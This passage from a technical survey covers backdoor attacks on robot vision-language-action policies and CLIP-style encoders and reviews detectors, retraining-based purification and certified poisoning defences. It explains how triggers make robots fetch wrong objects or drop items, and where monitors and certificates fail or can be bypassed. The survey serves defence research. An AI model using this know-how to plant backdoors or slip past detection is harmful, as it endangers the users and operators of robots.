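Several methods detect BadVLA easily because it strongly disrupts the policy. GoBA instead makes the robot smoothly fetch the wrong object, and TrustVLA detects only 18.6% of these attacks, with a 22.2% false alarm rate, even when it has seen all the tasks. The near-perfect results in TrustVLA's own paper therefore don't extend to every visual trigger, although a competing team ran this test, and TrustVLA's designers might have adapted it better.

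On unfamiliar tasks, TMT relies almost entirely on its second check to detect attacks. Without that check, its detection rate for GoBA falls from 83.4% to 0.6%. Its 8.6% false-alarm rate on GoBA is well above the limit that Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculated for stopping and starting over, though their limit doesn't account for damage.

Delayed detection is a bigger problem with DropVLA, an attack that makes the gripper open. When TMT caught this attack, the alarm came an average of 5.7 decisions after the trigger. OpenVLA-OFT makes eight movements per decision, so the delay was about 45 movements, long enough for the robot to drop whatever it was holding.

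On a real arm running π0.5, TMT detected every GoBA attempt on two unfamiliar tasks without a false alarm. RND, a much simpler detector that uses only the robot's own state, did equally well, so this test doesn't show that TMT's added complexity was needed. The test also did not measure whether the robot could finish its task after an alarm.

### Retraining the policy on matched scenes

*TMT* also reports preliminary results for removing the backdoor, which its authors call purification. They keep a frozen copy of the backdoored policy, $\pi$, as the teacher and train a second copy, $\pi_\psi$, as the student. The teacher chooses movements from a clean view, and the simulator carries them out in two matching scenes, one with the trigger and one without. The student then minimises

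$$L=\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert\pi_\psi(o,u)-\pi(o,u)\rVert^2+\lVert\pi_\psi(\tilde o,u)-\pi(o,u)\rVert^2\right]$$

where $u$ is the instruction, $o$ is the clean view and $\tilde o$ is the view with the trigger. The first term preserves normal behaviour, and the second teaches the student to act as if the trigger were absent. The table shows how often the policies completed the user's task.

| Attack | No trigger, before | No trigger, after | Trigger, before | Trigger, after |
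|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | 94.0% | 91.8% | 0.0% | 92.2% |
| GoBA | 95.0% | 94.6% | 0.4% | 94.8% |
| DropVLA | 94.0% | 94.4% | 0.0% | 95.5% |

These tests used LIBERO's group of long tasks, where TrustVLA reached 84.0% with BadVLA's trigger in view. Retraining did better on these tasks, but the defender needs to know the trigger to build the matching scenes. With TMT's detector, the defender doesn't need to know the trigger. An alarm might help someone identify the object that set it off, and they could then record the scene with and without that object, but the team did not test this. All the purification results come from a simulator.

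### Compression, noise and pruning

Fu and colleagues also tested two simpler defenses, heavy JPEG compression of the camera images and added random noise. With either one, robots backdoored by BadVLA or INFUSE still failed every triggered attempt. On the longest tasks, noise also cut the BadVLA policy's success rate without the trigger from 94% to 85%.

Restoring the 20% of modules that had changed most from the original checkpoint had little effect on the BadVLA backdoor. It lowered INFUSE's attack success rate to 60% on average, but the rate ranged from 21% to 99% across groups of tasks. Pruning neurons damaged the policy so badly that it completed none of 500 clean attempts on one group. Ordinary fine-tuning on clean demonstrations does not remove the INFUSE backdoor either.

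*Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible explanation for why altering pixels fails. The paper compares a CLIP model trained on poisoned data with a LLaVA model whose backdoor was in the layers after its clean image encoder. Changing the pixels weakened the backdoor in CLIP but barely affected the one in LLaVA. Spreading LLaVA's attention evenly over the image removed its backdoor, even though the trigger was still fully visible. If robots behave the same way, simple image changes could work better against a poisoned CLIP encoder than they did against BadVLA, but no robot experiment has tested this.

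Most of these evaluations used attackers who had not designed their backdoors to evade the defence, so real performance could be worse.

### Triggers that are not in the image

State Backdoor uses the arm's starting pose as its trigger, so repairing the camera images does not remove it. When Guo and colleagues compressed the images to 50% quality, the attack still succeeded 86% of the time, while normal task success fell sharply. Semantic Shield, which steers a model's visual attention towards meaningful regions, lowered the attack's average success rate only from 90.0% to 89.7%. Pruning up to 10% of the neurons left the attack's success rate above 90%. Making the arm return to a fixed pose before each task should be a simple way to remove the trigger, unless the attacker has also tampered with the joint sensors.

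Trigger phrases pose a similar problem. The DropVLA policies in *TMT*'s tests needed both the word "carefully" and a red dot, so erasing the dot should be enough to stop the attack. BackdoorVLA can work with a trigger word alone, which no change to the image would remove. TMT examines all the tokens entering the language model, so it might detect an odd phrase or pose that reaches the policy as a token, but every attack in its tests had a visual trigger.

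Monitoring a robot's behaviour could in principle detect a backdoor with any trigger, but only if the monitor has learned what normal behaviour looks like for the task. When RND was trained on all the LIBERO tasks, it detected 85.8% of GoBA attempts, with 3.4% false alarms. On unfamiliar tasks, it detected 0.6%, with 37.4% false alarms. Even on familiar tasks, the alarm came nearly 11 decisions, or about 86 movements, after the trigger.

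The reversed movements in State Backdoor should be easier to spot than GoBA's purposeful ones, though none of these detectors has been tested against State Backdoor. A check like *ActFovea*'s, which compares the camera images with the robot's movements, would probably miss GoBA because the arm moves exactly as the policy commands. To catch GoBA from behaviour alone, a monitor would have to recognise that the robot is reaching for an object the user didn't ask for. If that monitor used the same backdoored encoder as the policy, the trigger could mislead both.

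## Certified defences and what they guarantee

The evidence for the defences so far comes from tests against particular attacks. A certified defence replaces such tests with a proof. For one particular input $x$, it gives a number $r$ and guarantees that no change to at most $r$ training examples can alter the output:

$$A(D',x)=A(D,x)\quad\text{for every dataset } D' \text{ with } |D\ominus D'|\le r$$

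Here $A$ is the whole procedure of training on a dataset and then predicting, and $|D\ominus D'|$ is the number of examples that are in one dataset but not the other. Inserting or removing an example counts as one change, and altering an example counts as two because it removes the old version and inserts a new one. The proof holds however the attacker chooses the examples, so it also covers attacks not yet invented.

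The defender doesn't need the clean data to use this guarantee. Suppose they train on suspect data and calculate an $r$ of 20 for a picture. If the attacker made at most 20 changes, training on the clean data would have given the same answer for that picture. In a backdoor attack, the picture contains the trigger, and the certificate guarantees that the poisoned model gives it the same answer as a model trained on clean data would.

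A certified answer can still be wrong, because the guarantee is only that the poison didn't change it. Papers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and for which $r$ is at least as large as the attack. This figure is calculated as if the attacker could choose different poisons for each test input. A real attacker has to use the same poisons against all of them and would usually do less damage.

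### Voting by models that share no data

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) introduced a certified defence, DPA, that works with any kind of classifier. A hash function sorts the training examples into $k$ groups. In the paper's experiments, an image's group number is the remainder when the sum of its pixel values is divided by $k$. The group depends only on the example itself, so an inserted example can't move the others into different groups, as it could if examples were assigned by their position in a list.

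The defender then trains $k$ models, one on each group. The same group must always produce the same model, so the training code sorts the examples and fixes the random seed. Each model votes on the class of a picture, and the class with the most votes wins. Ties go to the class with the lower number.

Suppose an attacker inserts one example. It lands in one group, and the models for all the other groups stay exactly as they were. The worst the affected model can do is switch its vote from the winner to the runner-up. The winner then has one vote fewer and the runner-up one more, so the lead shrinks by two. Removing an example can do no more than that. After $r$ changes, at most $r$ models differ from before, and the lead has shrunk by at most $2r$. The winner is therefore safe as long as

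$$r\le\left\lfloor\frac{n_1-n_2-\tau}{2}\right\rfloor$$

where $n_1$ is the number of votes for the winner and $n_2$ the number for its strongest rival. The number $\tau$ is 1 if the rival would win a tie and 0 if it would lose one, and the brackets mean rounding down.

For example, suppose 1,000 models classify a picture: 700 vote "mug", 100 vote "knife", and the other votes are spread across other classes. The lead is 600 votes, so the certificate covers 300 inserted examples if "mug" wins ties and 299 if it doesn't. It covers only about 150 altered examples, because altering an example can affect both the group it leaves and the group it joins.

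Adding models raises the largest possible certificate, which is half the number of models, but leaves each model with less data. On the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi got the best result with 50 models. Half of the test images were correctly classified and certified against nine insertions or removals, and accuracy without an attack was 70.2%. With 250 models, half of the test images were certified against only five insertions or removals, and accuracy without an attack fell to 55.7%. With 1,000 models, accuracy was below 50% even without an attack.

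On MNIST, whose handwritten digits are much easier to learn, a vote among 3,000 models, each trained on about 20 images, certified half of the test images against 509 changes to the training set. The vote was right 93.4% of the time, even though a single model was right only 49.5% of the time.

### What this would do to a CLIP-style model

Carlini and Terzis planted their backdoor with 300 false pairs among 3 million. A guarantee against 300 insertions requires a lead of about 600 votes. Even if all the models agreed, the defender would need at least 600 of them, each trained on about 5,000 pairs. If the votes split 70% to 10%, as in the mug example, the defender would need 1,000 models, each trained on 3,000 pairs.

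A CLIP-style model can learn very little from 5,000 pairs, which is less than a sixth of one of CLIP's training batches and averages five pairs for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Yang and colleagues trained a CLIP model on a million pairs, and it reached only 9.6% accuracy on ImageNet. Models trained on a two-hundredth of that data would probably do little better than chance. Their votes would be spread across many classes, and without a clear lead for one class, the certificate would protect against almost no poisoned pairs.

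A larger dataset helps less than its size suggests. Splitting 400 million pairs among 600 models gives each about 670,000, still fewer than the model with 9.6% accuracy was trained on. Attacks on large datasets can also use more poison. Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images in LAION-400M for each target. Since every replacement counts as two changes, a certificate against one such attack would need a lead of 4,000 votes. That would require at least 4,000 models, each trained on at most 100,000 pairs.

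The defender could halve the number of models by assigning pairs to groups by caption alone. An attacker who buys expired domains can't change captions, so a poisoned pair would stay in its group and affect only one vote. Levine and Feizi use the same idea against attackers who can change only labels.

Voting also requires the models to produce answers that can be counted. Two encoders trained separately have unrelated embedding spaces, so averaging their embeddings of a mug would be meaningless. TidyBot could count votes for its categories, but it would have to run 600 encoders on every close-up. CLIPort would need a separate copy of its control layers for each encoder, and the votes would be for where to pick.

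### Getting more from the votes

DPA's proof assumes the worst case, in which every poisoned model would otherwise have voted for the winner. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) makes this assumption less pessimistic by using each example several times. The method sorts the data into $kd$ small groups, trains $kd$ models, and gives each group to $d$ of them. Each model still sees a share $1/k$ of the data on average, and each example still affects a share $1/k$ of the models. But the defender can now check how the $d$ models that use a given group voted. If some already vote for the runner-up, poisoning them doesn't help the attacker.

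As a share of all votes, one poisoned example in group $j$ can reduce the lead by at most

$$\frac{1}{k}\big(1+s_{1,j}-s_{2,j}\big)$$

where $s_{1,j}$ and $s_{2,j}$ are the shares of those $d$ models that vote for the winner and the runner-up. DPA always assumes a loss of $2/k$. If half of the $d$ models vote each way, the true limit is $1/k$. To certify against $r$ changes, the defender adds up the limits for the $r$ most damaging groups.

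Finite aggregation matched DPA's accuracy and slightly raised the share of certified test images, by up to 3.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 4.8 points on traffic signs. It needs $d$ times as many models as DPA, so using it for CLIP would take even more compute.

Bagging, an older method, draws each model's training examples at random with replacement, so one poison can reach several models and the certificate holds only with a stated probability. Wang and colleagues report that DPA certified over 46% of CIFAR-10 test images against 10 poisons, while random selection certified less than 40% and allowed a 0.1% chance of error. The attacker definitions differ slightly, so the comparison is approximate.

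### Noise in training

Randomised smoothing also relies on voting, but it trains each model on all the data with different random noise added. *RAB* (Weber et al., 2020) uses it to certify classifiers against backdoors. If an attacker changes the training images only slightly, the noise hides most of the change and the vote counts change little.

Levine and Feizi, whose method competes with *RAB*, point out that *RAB*'s budget limits the total change across all training images and allows no label changes. On 13,007 images of two handwritten digits, the largest certificate covered a change of two pixels in total. Such a guarantee wouldn't cover an attack that adds false captions.

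Differential privacy comes from research on protecting people's data. A randomised training procedure $M$ has this property if adding or removing one person's record hardly changes the probability of any result:

$$P\big(M(D)\in S\big)\le e^{\varepsilon}\,P\big(M(D')\in S\big)+\delta$$

Here $D$ and $D'$ differ in one record, $S$ is any set of possible results, and small values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ mean strong privacy. The same property limits poisoning, because if models trained on $D$ nearly always output "mug", models trained on $D'$ must usually do so too. The standard method, DP-SGD, limits each example's influence on a training step and then adds noise to the step.

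*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) extends this to attackers who change both the training data and the test image. This matters for backdoors because a trigger may also fool a clean model, as Liu and Zhang's faint noise sometimes did with LLaVA. An ordinary poisoning certificate could then hold even though the answer is wrong, because the clean and poisoned models would give the same answer. The joint certificate instead guarantees the answer the model would give without the trigger, provided the trigger is small enough.

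One version combines DPA with random noise on the test image. If the attacker makes $R$ changes to the data of $N$ models, the combined privacy loss is

$$\delta_{\text{joint}}(\varepsilon)=\frac{R}{N}+\Big(1-\frac{R}{N}\Big)\,\delta_{\text{test}}(\varepsilon)$$

The first term covers the share of models that the poison may have reached, all of which are treated as compromised. The second accounts for the effect of the altered test image on the remaining models.

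The experiments used ResNet18, a fairly small image classifier, on MNIST and CIFAR-10. One set of MNIST tests allowed the attacker to change the test image by a Euclidean distance of up to 0.2. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, turning just four black pixels white is a change of 2, so even a tiny visible patch would exceed the limit tenfold. The networks had also been pretrained on ImageNet, and the guarantee appears to cover only the data added afterwards. Certifying with DP-SGD also requires training many models to estimate the probabilities.

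### Following every possible outcome of training

*Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) analyses a single model and its training, whereas the methods described so far change how the model is trained or how it predicts. For every weight, it calculates an interval containing all the values that weight could reach under any allowed attack.

In each training step, the method bounds the gradient from every example, which is the direction and size of the change that the example calls for. If the attacker can replace examples with anything at all, a single poison could have an enormous gradient, so the training code clips each component to between $-\kappa$ and $\kappa$. Suppose a batch has $b$ examples and the attacker can replace $n$ of them. For any one weight, the average gradient is then at most

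$$g_{\max}=\frac{1}{b}\left(\sum_{i\in B} u_i+n\kappa\right)$$

where $u_i$ is the upper bound for example $i$, and $B$ contains the $b-n$ examples with the largest bounds. A similar formula gives the minimum. The two limits determine how far the weight's interval can move in this step. After the last step, a prediction is certified if every combination of weights within the intervals gives the same answer.

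The intervals are wider than necessary because the method assumes the worst poisons for each weight separately, although no single set of poisons could be the worst for all of them. They also tend to widen with more training steps and larger networks. On MNIST with flipped labels, DPA gave stronger guarantees than the interval method at every attack size tested, but it took about 20 hours to train its 3,000 models, while the interval method took a few seconds.

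In *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026) can calculate the worst-case damage exactly because they write the attack, every training step and the final test as one optimisation problem. A solver then searches for the worst possible attack. If it runs out of time before finishing, it still returns a valid but looser limit on the damage. The guarantee holds for one set of starting weights and one order of the data.

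The table shows how small these problems are.

| Method | What it trained | Training data | Budget examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPA | 50 small networks | 50,000 CIFAR-10 images | 9 insertions or removals |
| Weight intervals | Network with one hidden layer of 50 neurons | Household electricity readings | Small changes to as many as 10,000 examples |
| Weight intervals | Last layer of a small network | Retinal scans in batches of 6,000 | 10% of each batch |
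| Exact programming | One linear layer | 80 measured flowers | 8 replaced examples |
| Exact programming | One linear layer | 100 artificial points | 5 flipped labels |

With the artificial points, the solver had one hour for each problem and could not prove the exact answer for six or more flipped labels. Exact calculation can give much narrower intervals where it is feasible. In one test from the 2025 work, with a model of 10 weights and one flipped label, the interval method took two seconds and gave intervals with a total width of 340. An exact calculation reduced that width to 15 but took 54 minutes. Neither approach is close to certifying the training of an encoder as large as SigLIP.

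### Guarantees that start from a pretrained encoder

Certification is much easier if the defender trusts the encoder and protects only the data used afterwards. Levine and Feizi partly did this with a version of DPA for attackers who can change labels but not images. One network learns features from all the images without labels, and the defender divides only the labels among the voting classifiers. With 1,000 classifiers, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 89%, and half of the test images were certified against 392 changed labels. This is far more than ordinary DPA achieved, but the proof no longer covers poisoned images.

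Liu, Qu and colleagues (2022), in *Pre-trained Encoders in Self-Supervised Learning Improve Secure and Privacy-preserving Supervised Learning*, froze OpenAI's CLIP image encoder and trained 1,000 small classifiers on its features, each with a random sample of the labelled data. They then combined the classifiers by bagging. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 90.7%, and correctly classified images were certified against an average of 359 poisoned examples, or about 0.7% of the training set. Training the networks from scratch instead gave 56.6% accuracy and an average certificate of 21 poisoned examples. CLIP's features already separate most of the classes, so even a classifier trained on a small sample usually votes correctly.

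The same paper also tests a method that trains no classifiers. It finds the labelled images nearest to the test image in CLIP's feature space and takes a vote among their labels. One poison can displace at most one of these neighbours, so it can reduce the winning label's lead by at most two votes, as in DPA. The average certificate on CIFAR-10 rose to 929 poisons, with an accuracy of 86.5%. Adding a small white patch to the test images hardly changed the certificates from either method, because the patch had little effect on the clean encoder's output.

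Liu and colleagues assume a clean encoder, and their certificates don't cover poisoning in the 400 million pairs used to train it. Suppose a backdoor like BadEncoder's makes the encoder give a mug with a sticker the embedding of a knife. Every classifier built on that encoder will probably label the mug a knife, making the vote unanimous and the certificate as large as possible. The certificate correctly rules out poisoned labels as the cause, but a user who took it as a sign of safety would be misled.

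*Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (Lai, Xue and colleagues, 2025) certifies classifiers that learn each class from a few examples. Its method, LeFCert, measures the distance in CLIP's embedding space between the test image and each example of a class. It also uses the text encoder to measure how close the test image and the examples are to the class name. LeFCert then predicts the class with the lowest combined score.

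A poisoned example could make one of these distances extremely large or small, so LeFCert drops the largest and smallest ones. Suppose a class has ten examples and the method drops the three smallest and three largest distances, leaving those ranked fourth to seventh. An attacker who controls two examples can at worst replace two of the small distances with huge ones, so that the middle four are the distances that originally ranked sixth to ninth. This gives an upper limit on the class's score, and the same reasoning in the other direction gives a lower limit. The answer is certified if the winning class's upper limit stays below the lower limits of all the other classes, however the attacker divides the poisons among the classes.

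LeFCert was 98% accurate without an attack when given five classes of ten examples each from a set of small photos. FCert, an earlier method that ignores the class names, reached 88%. On a harder set based on ImageNet, LeFCert certified 92% of test images against three poisoned examples, compared with 70% for FCert. The standard tests use ten random tasks with one test image per class, so each of these percentages may come from only about 50 images.

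One variant also assumes a limit on how far the attacker can change each image. It certified 48% of the ImageNet-based test images against seven poisons, while the methods without that limit certified none. Another variant certifies many test images together, which is more realistic because the attacker has to choose one set of poisons for all of them. Against four poisons, it certified 94% of the small photos, compared with 37% for FCert.

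The attacker in this work can change the examples and their labels, but not CLIP. The limits on the scores depend on the embeddings of the test image and the class names, which the proof treats as fixed. A tampered image encoder could change the test image's embedding, and a tampered text encoder could change the class names' embeddings, without using any of the attacker's budget.

### Certificates for actions and rewards

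A certificate for a robot has to cover behaviour over many steps. *COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) addresses this for offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded episodes, called trajectories, and can't try out actions while it learns. The attacker can insert, remove or alter some of the trajectories.

*COPA* adapts DPA by sorting whole trajectories into groups, training a separate policy on each group, and letting the policies vote on every action. The lead in the vote certifies a single action by giving a number of trajectories that an attacker can change without changing what the agent does in that situation. The policies can also combine their votes over several recent steps, which can increase the lead when the best action stays the same for a while.

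The second kind of certificate gives a minimum for the total reward, which certifying each action along the agent's normal path can't do. If the poison changes one close vote, the agent may reach a situation it would never have met otherwise, and the later certificates on the original path no longer apply. The method therefore starts from the first step and follows every action that the attacker could force with a given budget. This produces a tree of possible episodes, and the lowest total reward in it is the guarantee.

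Wu and colleagues tested agents in two Atari games, Freeway and Breakout, and in a simulated highway, using three learning algorithms. Voting over several steps could substantially improve the certificates, but the results varied by environment and algorithm. Calculating the certificate for the total reward also requires knowing which state each action leads to. A simulator can provide this information, but it can't be known in the physical world with the certainty that a proof requires.

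### Contrastive pretraining and vision-language-action models

None of the certificates described here covers a complete vision-language-action model or the contrastive pretraining of an encoder. DPA could in principle apply to either, because its proof does not depend on how the models learn.

Voting certificates are much more practical for robot demonstrations than for web captions. Huang, Chen and colleagues attacked robot policies with five poisoned demonstrations out of 500. If the attacker inserted these five, certification would require a lead of about ten votes, and therefore at least ten policies, each trained on 50 demonstrations. If the attacker altered five existing demonstrations, it would take 20 policies, each trained on 25. Fine-tuning 20 copies of OpenVLA is expensive but possible. The builder would have to hash whole demonstrations into groups, as *COPA* does with trajectories,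 because frames from one poisoned recording could otherwise end up in every group.

The policies would still have to be nearly unanimous to cover all five poisons, which would be difficult because two good policies may choose slightly different movements for the same camera image. OpenVLA outputs movements as discrete tokens, so these small differences could split the vote. Policies such as π0.5 output continuous movements, which would have to be combined another way, such as by taking the median. A certificate for one movement would also guarantee little about the whole task.

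All the copies would also start from the same pretrained weights. If someone had planted a backdoor in those weights, as INFUSE does, every copy could inherit it and all of them could vote for the attacker's movement. The certificate would protect against bad demonstrations from the builder's own contributors, but not against a malicious checkpoint supplier or poisoned web data. To extend the certificate to web data, the builder would have to pretrain a separate encoder for each vote, which would again leave each encoder with only 5,000 pairs.
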